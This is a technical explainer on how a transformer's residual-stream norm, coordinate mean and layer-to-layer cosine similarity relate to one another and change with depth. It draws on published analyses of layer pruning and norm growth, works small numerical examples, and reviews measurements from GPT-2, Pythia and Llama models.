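# Activation norm, mean and layer-to-layer cosine similarity as measures of how a transformer's residual stream changes with depth

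## The residual stream and the three statistics

Most current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Each layer adds its output to each list, and the running total is called the residual stream.

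Researchers often summarise how the residual stream changes through the layers with three numbers per layer: the norm, or length, of the stream's vector; the mean of its entries; and the cosine similarity between the vector before the layer and the vector after it. The appeal is mostly practical, since all three come from a forward pass (one run of the model over some text), need no labels or further training, and take only a few lines of code to plot against layer number. People then draw conclusions from the curves, for instance that a layer which barely turns the vector does little and that an engineer could delete it. But it is not obvious how much anyone can infer about what a layer computes from how far, and in what direction, it moves a vector.

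### From tokens to a stream of vectors

A token's vector is an ordered list of d numbers, called coordinates. The model first looks the token up in its embedding table, a table of such vectors learned in training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer, which was built for translation and had a d of 512. That model added a second vector of 512 numbers to each token's vector to encode the token's position in the sentence. Present models use longer vectors. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 coordinates per token.

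The term "residual stream" comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an attempt to reverse-engineer very small transformers. They define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. They think of it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. Each token position has its own stream, so a text of 200 tokens has 200 vectors moving through the model side by side.

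The vector h_l is the input to layer l at one token position. A model with L layers has L + 1 states for each token, from the embedding h_0 to the final state h_L.

### What one layer does

Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weighted sum of vectors derived from the tokens in the sequence, and in a language model it uses only the current token and earlier ones. The feed-forward sublayer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

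Most large language models use an arrangement known as pre-norm. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write it in four lines:

a_l = Attention_l(Norm(h_l))

ĥ_l = h_l + a_l

m_l = MLP_l(Norm(ĥ_l))

h_(l+1) = ĥ_l + m_l

The first line makes a rescaled copy of the stream and feeds the copy to the attention sublayer. The second adds the output, a_l, to the original vector and not to the copy. The third and fourth lines repeat the procedure for the MLP, starting from the stream as attention has left it. Over the whole layer the stream gains the update

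u_l = a_l + m_l = h_(l+1) − h_l

so anyone who has recorded the states can recover the update by subtraction.

Every state has the same number of coordinates because the equations add vectors entry by entry, which requires the vectors to have equally many entries. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as their reason for fixing the outputs of the embedding and every sublayer at 512 coordinates. A sublayer can use a different width internally (their MLP expanded to 2,048), but its output must have the same width as the stream. The shared width makes it possible to compute a cosine between any two states of a token, however many layers apart.

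Vaswani and colleagues instead added each sublayer's output to the stream and then normalised the sum, so the stream itself was rescaled at every sublayer. This arrangement is now called post-norm. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, compared the two orders and found that pre-norm models train without the slow "warm-up" of the learning rate that post-norm models need. A pre-norm model normalises the stream itself only once, after the last layer and just before the prediction, so the stream's length can change from layer to layer until then.

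Unrolling the equations over all layers gives

h_L = h_0 + u_0 + u_1 + … + u_(L−1)

which Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, take as the starting point for their work on deleting layers. It is easy to read too much into this sum. The terms are not independent, since each layer computes its update from the total so far. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on the architecture, works through what happens when someone adds an extra vector v to the stream at some middle layer. The final state is not the old final state plus v. The MLPs and the normalisation are non-linear, and attention draws on other positions, so every later update can change as well. Addition describes how the outputs combine. It gives no guarantee about how a change made early on will show up at the end.

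### The two normalisations

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older of the two operations that the word "Norm" can stand for in the block equations. For a vector x with d coordinates, LayerNorm first computes their mean μ and their standard deviation σ:

μ = (x_1 + … + x_d) / d

σ² = ((x_1 − μ)² + … + (x_d − μ)²) / d

It then subtracts the one and divides by the other:

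LayerNorm(x)_i = γ_i · (x_i − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β_i

The model learns one gain γ_i and one shift β_i for each coordinate. The constant ε prevents division by zero; *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives 10⁻⁶ as a typical value.

RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that LayerNorm owes its success to the rescaling and that the centring is dispensable, and they proposed

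RMSNorm(x)_i = g_i · x_i / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d)

with a learned gain g_i. In their tests it matched LayerNorm in quality and cut running time by between 7% and 64%, depending on the model. RMSNorm has since largely replaced LayerNorm in language models. The two agree exactly (gains and shifts aside) when the coordinates of x have a mean of zero.

Before the gain and shift, both operations return a vector of length √d, whatever the length of the input. Doubling every coordinate of the stream therefore leaves the sublayer's input unchanged, apart from the negligible effect of ε. This means a sublayer in a pre-norm model has access to the stream's direction but not its length. When interpreting a norm curve, it matters that a change in length alone doesn't change the update a sublayer computes. It does change how far that update turns the stream, because an update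 of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.

### Length and mean

The norm of a state is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates:

‖h_l‖ = √(h_(l,1)² + … + h_(l,d)²)

A layer's growth factor is the norm after the layer divided by the norm before it. In trained pre-norm models, this factor is usually above 1.

"The mean" can refer to two things, and a plot labeled "mean activation" may show either. The coordinate mean is the average of one vector's d coordinates, and it is the μ that LayerNorm subtracts. The mean vector is the average of many tokens' vectors at the same layer. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) computes a mean vector by averaging each of the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B over 1,000 text samples.

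Unlike the norm, the coordinate mean depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that if the stream and every matrix that interacts with it are rotated together, the model behaves exactly as before. Such a rotation preserves lengths and angles but can change the coordinate mean, which measures how far the vector extends along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Their argument sets normalisation aside, however, and LayerNorm does single out this direction. It subtracts the mean, which removes the vector's component along that direction, so the sublayers never receive it. RMSNorm gives the direction no special role, so in a model that uses it, the coordinate mean depends on a choice of axes that the architecture leaves open.

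### Two cosines that are easy to confuse

The cosine of the angle between two vectors x and y is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The adjacent-layer cosine is the cosine similarity between one token's state before and after a layer, cos(h_l, h_(l+1)).

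Two other measures restate the same comparison. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, define the Block Influence of a layer as one minus the adjacent-layer cosine, averaged over texts and token positions, and use it to rank layers for deletion. Gromov and colleagues prefer the angle itself and divide it by π, so that the result runs from 0 to 1:

d(h_l, h_(l+n)) = arccos(cos(h_l, h_(l+n))) / π

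They apply angular distance to states n layers apart as well as to neighbours, and they do not expect the choice of angle over cosine to matter much. The choice cannot affect the ranking of single vectors, since the angle always rises as the cosine falls, but it can change the shape of a curve. For small angles, one minus the cosine shrinks with the square of the angle. Reducing a turn from 10 degrees to 5 lowers it from 0.015 to 0.004, while the angular distance only halves, from 0.056 to 0.028. A stretch of layers can therefore look flat on one scale and visibly sloped on the other.

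The remaining measures concern the update. Fernando and Guitchounts plot its norm, ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖, which they call velocity. Csordás and colleagues divide this norm by the norm of the stream the update is added to, which gives the relative update size ‖u_l‖ / ‖h_l‖. They do the same for each sublayer: ‖a_l‖ / ‖h_l‖ for attention and ‖m_l‖ / ‖h_l + a_l‖ for the MLP. They also compute cos(u_l, h_l), the cosine between the update and the stream it is added to.

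Readers tend to confuse the cosine between a layer's update and the stream it is added to with the adjacent-layer cosine. Suppose a layer adds a vector equal to half the current state. The stream grows by half and keeps its direction, so both cosines are 1. If the layer instead adds the negative of that vector, the stream shrinks by half and still keeps its direction. The adjacent-layer cosine is again 1, but the cosine between update and stream is −1. Readers therefore can't tell from a report that "the cosine is close to 1" whether the layer reinforced what was there or cancelled half of it, unless the report also specifies which two vectors were compared.

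Csordás and colleagues suggest that if the stream stores its features in orthogonal directions, the sign of the update's cosine shows what a layer does. A positive value means that the layer strengthens existing features, a negative value means that it erases them, and zero means that it writes something new. A layer's contribution stays in the sum until a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads erase features in this way. Csordás and colleagues note two limits to their interpretation. Models probably store more features than they have coordinates (superposition), in which case the features cannot all be orthogonal. Also, when a layer writes something new while strengthening or erasing something old, the cosine does not reflect the new part.

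### Taking the measurements

The procedure is much the same everywhere. The researcher runs some text through the model and stores the vector h_l at every layer and position, then computes the statistic for each token separately and averages over tokens and texts to get one number per layer.

The order of the last two steps matters. If two tokens have exactly opposite vectors at some layer, the average of their norms can be large, but the norm of their mean vector is zero. The order also matters for cosines. If all tokens share a large common component, the mean vectors of two successive layers can be almost parallel even when the individual token vectors change direction considerably.

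Studies also differ in which tokens they include and what text they use. Men and colleagues average over all positions in unlabelled samples from PG19, a collection of books. Gromov and colleagues use only the last token of each sequence, on 10,000 samples of web text. They do this because each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position's vector can depend on the whole sequence. Fernando and Guitchounts also use only the last token, in Wikipedia passages of 100 to 500 characters, but they record the stream twice per layer, once before attention and once before the MLP. Their 32-layer model therefore yields 64 states, and each cosine between neighbouring states in their plots spans one sublayer, while Men and colleagues' spans two. Csordás and colleagues take most of their results from ten school-level mathematics problems. Because of these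 differences, two published curves for "cosine similarity by layer" may show different quantities.

### An example with four coordinates

Suppose a model's residual stream has only four coordinates, and a token's vector entering some layer is h = (2, −1, 0, 1). The layer's two sublayers together add u = (0, 1, 1, 0), so the vector leaving the layer is h + u = (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Statistic | Calculation | Value |
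|---|---|---|
| Norm before the layer | √(4 + 1 + 0 + 1) | 2.449 |
| Norm after the layer | √(4 + 0 + 1 + 1) | 2.449 |
| Growth factor | 2.449 / 2.449 | 1 |
| Coordinate mean before | (2 − 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 | 0.5 |
| Coordinate mean after | (2 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 | 1 |
| Adjacent-layer cosine | 5 / 6 | 0.833 |
| Block Influence, for this one token | 1 − 5/6 | 0.167 |
| Angular distance | arccos(5/6) / π | 0.186 |
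| Relative update size | √2 / √6 | 0.577 |
| Cosine between update and stream | −1 / (√2 · √6) | −0.289 |

The norm does not change at this layer, even though the vector turns by about 34 degrees and the update is more than half as long as the vector. The layer cancels the −1 in the second coordinate, which subtracts 1 from the sum of squares, and writes a 1 into the third, which adds 1 back. A norm curve can therefore be flat even if the direction changes a lot at every layer.

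In this example, the cosine between the two states is 0.833 and the cosine between the update and the stream is −0.289. Csordás and colleagues take a negative value as an indication of erasure, and the layer did erase the second coordinate. It also wrote an equally large value into the third coordinate, but the sign doesn't reflect this because that coordinate was zero beforehand and so contributes nothing to the dot product.

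The angle between the old and new states at the next sublayer's input depends on the normalisation. RMSNorm (with all gains equal to 1) shrinks the new state to length 2 and leaves the angle at 34 degrees. LayerNorm first subtracts the coordinate mean, which turns the old state into (1.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5) and the new one into (1, −1, 0, 0). The cosine between these is 0.949, an angle of about 18 degrees. Almost half of the original angle came from the shift in the coordinate mean, which LayerNorm removes before the sublayer's computation.

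## What adding vectors implies before any model is measured

The growth factor, the adjacent-layer cosine, the relative update size and the cosine between update and stream all describe the same addition of two vectors, so they cannot vary independently. Some features of published curves follow from the addition alone and would appear even in an untrained network.

### Any layer as a triangle

For one token at one layer, h is the vector before the layer, u is the update, and h + u is the vector after it. The growth factor is g, the adjacent-layer cosine is s, the relative update size ‖u‖ / ‖h‖ is r, and the cosine between u and h is c.

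The squared length of h + u is ‖h‖² + ‖u‖² + 2(h · u). Dividing by ‖h‖² gives

g² = 1 + r² + 2rc

The dot product of the old vector with the new one is ‖h‖² + h · u, and dividing this by ‖h‖² gives gs = 1 + rc. Together the two equations yield the cosine:

s = (1 + rc) / √(1 + r² + 2rc)

The same steps work in the other direction, starting from u as the difference between the two states:

r² = 1 + g² − 2gs

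c = (gs − 1) / r

This is the law of cosines for a triangle with sides 1, r and g. In the four-coordinate example above, g was 1 and s was 5/6, so r² = 2 − 10/6 = 1/3. This gives r = 0.577 and c = (5/6 − 1) / 0.577 = −0.289. Both values match the table, although this calculation does not use the update itself.

Someone who has a token's growth factor and its adjacent-layer cosine therefore also has the relative size of the update and its angle to the stream. One of the two without the other isn't enough. Here are four layers that all have an adjacent-layer cosine of 0.95, which is a turn of about 18 degrees:

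| Growth factor g | Relative update size r | Cosine between update and stream c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.346 | −0.693 |
| 1 | 0.316 | −0.158 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 1.095 | 0.822 |

A plot of the cosine alone would show four identical points.

Each statistic sets a minimum for r, the length of the update relative to the stream. The growth factor g implies that r is at least |g − 1|, and a positive cosine s implies that r is at least √(1 − s²). Even a cosine of 0.99 requires an update of at least 14% of the stream's length. The cosine sets no maximum, because a layer can also lengthen the vector without turning it.

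If a layer changes the vector but preserves its length, the cosine between update and stream must be negative, because setting g = 1 in the first equation gives c = −r/2. Any new orthogonal component makes the vector longer, so the layer has to shorten it along its original direction to keep the norm constant. Csordás and colleagues interpret negative cosines as erasure. This shortening is erasure in their sense, but the sign adds nothing to what the flat norm curve already shows.

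*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) records r and c at each layer of GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Phi and Llama models. For a single token, these two statistics determine g and s. However, r and s do not always determine g and c. If r is 0.4 and s is 0.95, the growth factor g could be 1.2, with c equal to 0.35, or 0.7, with c equal to −0.84.

The update can also be split into a part parallel to the stream and a part orthogonal to it, as *Revisiting Residual Connections* (2025) does. Relative to the stream, the parallel part has length r|c| and the orthogonal part has length r√(1 − c²). Only the orthogonal part can tilt the vector. This explains the difference between two scores that Men and colleagues test for ranking layers, Block Influence and "relative magnitude". Relative magnitude is the norm of the update divided by the norm of the stream after the layer, or r/g. When the update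 is orthogonal to the stream, r/g equals √(1 − s²), so the two scores rank layers identically. If a layer lengthens the vector by half without turning it, its Block Influence is zero but its relative magnitude is 0.33.

### The equations fail for averages

These equations hold for individual tokens. Published curves show averages over many tokens, and putting those averages into the equations can give wrong answers.

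Suppose a layer doubles one token's vector without turning it, and turns another token's vector by 90 degrees without changing its length.

| | g | s | r | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second token | 1 | 0 | 1.414 | −0.707 |
| True average | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.207 | 0.146 |
| Computed from average g and s | | | 1.323 | −0.189 |

The computed value of c has the wrong sign because the equations contain products. The equation gs = 1 + rc still holds when we average the products gs and rc over tokens, but the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

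*Write Back the Δ* (2026) computes the cosine and the relative displacement between pairs of layers on 1,000 windows of web text, each 1,024 tokens long. (Relative displacement is r for two states that may be several layers apart, and the equations still hold.) The paper averages each quantity separately over tokens and, for its summary curves, again over all pairs of layers the same distance apart. This is a reasonable way to describe a model, but a reader cannot recover the growth factor or c from the two curves. A researcher who wants all four statistics should compute them for each token before averaging.

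The gap between the true and computed values is small when tokens behave alike and largest when a few behave very differently from the rest.

### Small updates barely change the cosine

After the layer, the vector extends 1 + rc along its old direction and r√(1 − c²) at right angles to it, in units of its old length. The tangent of the angle it turns through is the second number divided by the first. For small r this angle is about r√(1 − c²) radians, and the cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2. So

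1 − s ≈ r²(1 − c²) / 2

The left side is the token's contribution to Block Influence, which therefore shrinks with the square of the update's size. For updates orthogonal to the stream the exact values are:

| Relative update size r | Angle turned | Adjacent-layer cosine s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6° | 0.99995 |
| 0.05 | 2.9° | 0.99875 |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 16.7° | 0.958 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.707 |

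On a plot with an axis from 0 to 1, the first three rows are indistinguishable from 1.

An update of 1% may still matter a lot to later layers. A neuron in a later MLP multiplies the normalised stream by a list of weights, so it responds to the stream's component along one direction. In a space of d dimensions, the component of a random vector along a given direction is typically about 1/√d of the vector's length. Llama 3.1 8B's stream has 4,096 dimensions, so this is 1/64, or 1.6%. If an update of 1% of the stream's length lies exactly along the neuron's direction, it changes the component there by 64% of its typical size. The neuron could therefore receive a very different input even though the adjacent-layer cosine is 0.99995. A cosine near 1 doesn't show whether trained layers use such small updates, so this has to be tested empirically.

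### Equal updates at right angles

Now suppose that every layer adds a vector of the same length, at right angles to everything already in the stream. Counting the embedding as the first vector, a stream made of l such vectors has l times the squared length of one of them, by Pythagoras. The norm therefore grows as √l. For the next layer r = 1/√l and c = 0, which gives

g = √((l + 1) / l)

s = √(l / (l + 1))

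The cosine is 0.707 when l is 1, 0.953 when l is 10, 0.984 when l is 30 and 0.994 when l is 80. Block Influence falls roughly as 1/(2l).

By construction, every layer here adds a vector of the same length in a new direction. The cosine between successive layers rises only because the sum they add to grows longer. So a cosine that rises with depth in a real model is not, on its own, evidence that later layers add less.

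The layer-to-layer cosine also depends on the length of the embedding. If the embedding is ten times as long as each update, its squared length is a hundred times as large, and the cosine is already 0.995 at the first layer. The cosine is lower between states that are more layers apart. Between the states at l = 30 and l = 40 it is √(30/40), or 0.866, even though each single step in between has a cosine of at least 0.983.

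Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so if each layer's update pointed in a random direction unrelated to the stream, it would be nearly at right angles to the stream. Right-angled updates are therefore a natural reference for trained models.

De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, found the same law in image networks that also add each block's output to a running sum. They analysed the networks before training, when the weights are random with mean zero. Each block's output is then uncorrelated with the sum it joins, so the variances add. If each block normalises its input, its output has a variance of about 1 at any depth. The sum entering block l therefore has a variance of about l, and the block contributes a fraction 1/(l + 1) of the variance of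 the new sum. They confirmed the linear growth by simulation.

De and Smith think such networks are trainable because of the small share. To test this, they removed the normalisation and multiplied each block's output by a learnable number that started at one over the square root of the number of blocks. Networks of 1,000 layers then reached 94.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, compared with 94.6% with normalisation. When the multiplier started at 1, training failed at both 100 and 1,000 layers. So a network can learn well even if its blocks barely change the sum at the start of training, though the experiment doesn't measure how much each block contributes afterwards.

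### Pre-norm transformers before training

Xiong and colleagues prove a similar result for pre-norm transformers. At initialisation, the expected squared norm of the stream at layer l satisfies

(1 + l/2) · d ≤ E‖h_l‖² ≤ (1 + 3l/2) · d

The proof adds up how much squared length each sublayer contributes. Normalisation gives every sublayer an input of squared length d. The MLP multiplies this input by a random matrix, sets the negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by a second random matrix. Setting the negative values to zero halves the expected squared length, so the MLP contributes d/2. The attention sublayer averages the normalised vectors of all tokens. It contributes close to zero if those vectors cancel and d if they are identical. Each layer therefore adds between d/2 and 3d/2.

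The proof assumes a simplified model with one attention head, square weight matrices and Gaussian inputs. The matrices that determine the attention weights start at zero, so attention is spread evenly over the tokens. The result concerns an expected value, but Xiong and colleagues checked real initialised models and found that the norms seldom exceeded their expected value by more than 10%.

The most important step drops the dot product between a sublayer's output and the stream. The expected dot product is zero because the weights are random, have mean zero and do not depend on the stream. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) uses the same independence to add the residual connection's contribution at initialisation, though the cosine it predicts is between different tokens at one layer, not between layers. Training removes the independence because it adjusts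 the weights to the vectors that pass through them.

Treating the norms as equal to their expected size turns the bounds into a rough prediction for the cosine, namely the square root of the ratio between successive squared norms. At l = 30, this is 0.985 if each layer adds d/2 to the squared norm and 0.984 if each adds 3d/2. The amount attention adds, which the proof leaves uncertain, therefore hardly affects the prediction.

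Men and colleagues build on this lemma in an appendix to *ShortGPT*, to explain why successive layers in pre-norm models are so similar. They assume RMSNorm and coordinates with a mean of zero. From the lemma they conclude that the norm of the stream grows in proportion to √L, where L is the depth. The output of a sublayer stays bounded as L grows, because its input always has the same length. The cosine between input and output is then at least

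Θ(√(L / (L + 1))) − O(√(1 / (L + 1)))

where Θ and O hide constants that do not depend on L. They take the first term to approach 1 while the second approaches zero, so similarity rises with depth.

The conclusion holds, but the bound is loose. With both constants equal to 1, it guarantees a cosine of only 0.80 at L = 30. The subtraction allows for an update that points against the stream, but doesn't account for how such an update also shortens the new vector, which raises the cosine. The triangle formed by the stream, the update and their sum gives a tighter bound. If the update is r times as long as the stream, with r < 1, it can turn the stream by at most arcsin r, so the cosine is at least √(1 − r²). With r = 1/√30, this is 0.983 for an update in any direction.

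Men and colleagues suggest that a deep layer may play a relatively small role and that removing it may do little harm. They acknowledge that the analysis covers only randomly initialised models, and they cite measurements for the claim that trained models show high similarity too. However, the mathematics doesn't show that high similarity makes a layer redundant, because the cosine rises with depth even in a randomly initialised model, where no layer has learned anything. Whether deep layers can be removed from a trained model with little harm has to be tested by removing them.

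### Square-root and exponential growth

Without normalisation, each block's output in the networks that De and Smith study has the same variance as its input. Adding the two doubles the variance at every block, so the norm grows exponentially, by a factor of √2 per block. The ratio r is 1 throughout, so the adjacent-layer cosine stays at 0.707 instead of rising.

Pre-norm removes this mechanism, because a longer stream no longer produces a longer update. The norm can still grow exponentially, but only if the updates grow along with the stream, which they do not do at initialisation. According to *Peri-LN* (2025), the variance in pre-norm models rises linearly with depth at the start of training and can accumulate exponentially once training has amplified the sublayers' outputs. Exponential growth in a trained pre-norm model is therefore a sign of something learned, whereas square-root growth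 can occur without training.

Total growth is a poor way to tell exponential growth from the square-root law. At 4.5% per layer, roughly the rate in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, the norm grows by a factor of 8.3 over 48 layers, compared with 7 under the square-root law. The shape of the curve distinguishes them better. On a logarithmic axis, exponential growth is a straight line, while the square-root curve flattens as its growth factor per layer falls from 1.41 at the first layer to 1.01 at the last. With orthogonal updates, exponential growth by a factor of g per layer also keeps the cosine similarity between adjacent layers constant at 1/g.

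A growth factor of 1.045 is compatible with very different updates:

| Cosine between update and stream c | Relative update size r | Adjacent-layer cosine s |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.419 | 0.917 |
| 0 | 0.303 | 0.957 |
| 0.1 | 0.219 | 0.978 |
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 1 |

For the norm to grow by 4.5% per layer, an update orthogonal to the residual stream has to be nearly seven times as long as a parallel one. Raising c, the cosine between the update and the stream, from 0 to 0.1 cuts the required length by more than a quarter. The same norm curve could therefore come from layers that each turn the vector by 17 degrees or from layers that only stretch it.

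The norm curve does give a lower bound on what the two sublayers write. The length of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the lengths, so ‖h_l + a_l + m_l‖ is at most ‖h_l‖ + ‖a_l‖ + ‖m_l‖. Dividing by ‖h_l‖ and rearranging gives

g − 1 ≤ (‖a_l‖ + ‖m_l‖) / ‖h_l‖

If the stream's norm grows by 5% at some layer, the norms of the attention and MLP outputs must add up to at least 5% of the stream's norm, and they add up to exactly 5% only if both outputs point along the stream. If the combined update is orthogonal to the stream, its norm must be 32% of the stream's. The individual outputs can also be much larger than the combined update, because the MLP may cancel part of what attention wrote. Neither the norm nor the cosine similarity measured across the whole layer would show this cancellation.

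## How the norm grows with depth in trained models

In an untrained pre-norm transformer, the norm of the residual stream grows roughly with the square root of the layer number. In many trained models, it grows exponentially over long stretches of layers. In GPT-2 XL, it rises by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, which multiplies it by 4.9, while square-root growth would multiply it by less than 3.

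The GPT-2 XL figure comes from several dozen short prompts, most of which GPT-4 generated to resemble the model's training text. It excludes the first token position, whose norm changes irregularly with depth. For other GPT-2 models, Meta's OPT models, and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and Pythia models, the curves of norm against depth also have stretches that look straight on a logarithmic axis.

The smallest models, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 small, grow faster than exponentially, so the growth factor itself rises with depth. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the coordinates goes from about 2 at layer 0 to nearly 16 at layer 11, an average of 21% per layer. (When the coordinate mean is zero, the standard deviation is just the norm divided by √d. The software behind these measurements rewrites the weights to make the mean zero, without changing the model's output.)

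In some of the EleutherAI models, the norm falls in the last two layers. The vocabulary may be the cause, because the last layers prepare the stream for a prediction over it. Pythia models have nearly the same architecture as OPT models but use a different tokenizer and have larger embedding tables. This explanation is a guess, and a vocabulary effect should also appear in the first layer, which shows no similar irregularity.

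### Larger weights, or something in the stream

In GPT-2 XL, the norm of the MLP output grows at about the same rate as that of the residual stream, 4.5% per layer, and the norm of the attention output grows at a similar rate until about layer 30. Because of normalisation, the growth of the stream doesn't by itself make these outputs grow.

Later layers may produce longer outputs because they have larger weights. Alternatively, some property of the stream that survives normalisation, such as the number of features it contains, may make later outputs longer.

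A small example shows how the second could work. The vectors x = (−1, 1, −1, 1) and y = (−1, 1, 1, 1) have the same length. Suppose an MLP has two neurons with weights 100 · (−1, 1, −1, 1) and 100 · (−1, 0, 1, 0). The neurons' inputs are 400 and 0 for x, and 200 and 200 for y. A sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, turns these into (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), with lengths of 1.12 and 1.41. So y, which contains both features, gives the longer output.

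However, the result depends on the activation function. ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it reverses the order, giving output lengths of 400 for x and 283 for y. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. The example therefore shows that equally long inputs can give outputs of different lengths, but not that more features mean a longer output.

If the weights cause the growth, it should also appear when every layer receives the same kind of input. In attention, each head multiplies the vectors it attends to by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. The product of the two, called the output-value matrix, determines how long a vector the head writes. The Frobenius norm of this matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) equals the root-mean-square length of its output for random inputs with independent coordinates of mean 0 and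 variance 1. In GPT-2 XL, the Frobenius norms of the output-value matrices rise with depth at about the same rate as the norm of the actual attention output.

This supports the first explanation, but the match is incomplete. Applying all 25 matrices to one random vector and adding the results gives an output about five times as long as the real one. The calculation ignores the attention weights, and real heads may attend strongly to the first token, whose contribution could be small. Random vectors may also be poor substitutes for real residual stream states.

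The MLP test uses random input vectors with mean 0 and variance 1. The norm of the MLP outputs grows at the expected 4.5% per layer only from layer 30 to layer 43, which is less than half of the range of layers the test is meant to explain. Random inputs also produce outputs with much larger norms than real inputs do, and they activate about four times as many neurons.

The norms of the MLP weight matrices grow much more slowly than 4.5% per layer. Part of the difference comes from the share of active neurons, which rises exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20. This share also rises for random inputs, so the cause is in the layers' parameters, even though it isn't visible in the norms of the matrices.

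The evidence therefore favours the explanation that larger outputs are built into the parameters, at least for part of the depth. It does not rule out a contribution from the stream, because the MLPs clearly respond differently to random and real vectors of equal length, which is the kind of effect the second explanation requires.

GPT-2 XL's norm grows much more with depth than it would if each sublayer's output were uncorrelated with the residual stream, so the outputs must point partly in the stream's direction.

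These tests also cannot separate the weights from the normalisation gains, because the software folds each gain into the matrix that follows it. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined the gains separately in 16 open models from nine families and found that they grow with depth, most clearly in the normalisation before the MLP. In Llama 2 7B, their average rises almost steadily from layer to layer, and about 99% of the coordinates follow the same trend. Srivastava and Kanan interpret the gains as a code for the layer's position. A simpler interpretation is that they make later sublayers write longer vectors into a longer stream. The gains alone cannot establish either interpretation, because halving the matrix that follows would exactly offset a doubled gain.

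### Why training might favour growth

One proposed reason for the growth is that it is easier for a layer to outweigh old information than to delete it. To remove a vector v from the stream, a layer must add −v at v's actual length. But the layer's input is a rescaled copy of the stream, in which v's length depends on the norm of the whole stream. If the layer's output is calibrated for a stream of norm 100 and the actual norm is 125, the layer removes only 80% of v. Writing new information at a larger size avoids this problem, because old content then shrinks relative to the total. At 4.5% growth per layer, the relative size of a fixed vector halves about every 16 layers.

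*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) describes the same limitation in what a layer writes to the stream. A layer can learn to match the stream's average norm, but its output will be too small for tokens whose stream has an unusually large norm and too large for tokens whose stream has an unusually small one.

How serious this is depends on how predictable the norm is. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that norms cluster tightly in seven Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, based on 40 prompts per model and averages over layers. If the norm is that predictable, a layer could learn roughly the right size for −v. Trained models do seem to delete things, since Csordás and colleagues found that much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B writes updates that point against the residual stream.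 Deletion is therefore probably possible but imprecise, and the falling norms at the end of some EleutherAI models are consistent with this.

Exponential growth may also serve no purpose. When a system repeats similar steps, small differences between its states often grow or shrink exponentially, which is why gradients can explode or vanish in deep networks. The norm could grow for the same reason. The analogy is loose, though, because states can diverge without their norms growing, and the residual connections of a pre-norm model give gradients a direct path that avoids much of the problem. Another suggestion is that training changes the last layers most and so leaves them with the largest weights, but a simple simulation of this idea did not produce an exponential pattern.

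A cleaner test would be to train a model that multiplies the old stream by 1/1.045, or 0.957, before each layer adds its update. Old content would then fade without any growth in the weights. If weights normally grow because this helps new updates outweigh old content, they should grow less in this model.

Weight decay, a standard training technique that penalises large weights, makes the proposal harder to assess. Csordás and colleagues and Figliolia and Millidge both argue that it discourages later layers from increasing their outputs to keep pace with the growing stream. Yet the norm grows with depth in OPT and GPT-Neo, which were trained with a weight decay of 0.1, and in Pythia, which was trained with 0.01. Either the growth helps prediction enough to justify the penalty, or it can occur without incurring the penalty.

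Layers may well enlarge their outputs without a weight-decay penalty, because many training programs exempt the normalisation gains from weight decay. A layer can then raise d gains instead of the millions of entries in its matrices. The rising gains that Srivastava and Kanan found are consistent with this.

Still, weight decay appears to have some effect. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) compared training runs with different amounts of weight decay and found that the stream's coordinates had lower variance in runs with stronger decay. They attribute this to sparsity, since decay pushes many weights close to zero. Smaller weights also produce smaller outputs, which would lower the variance too.

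### Exponential, linear or stepped

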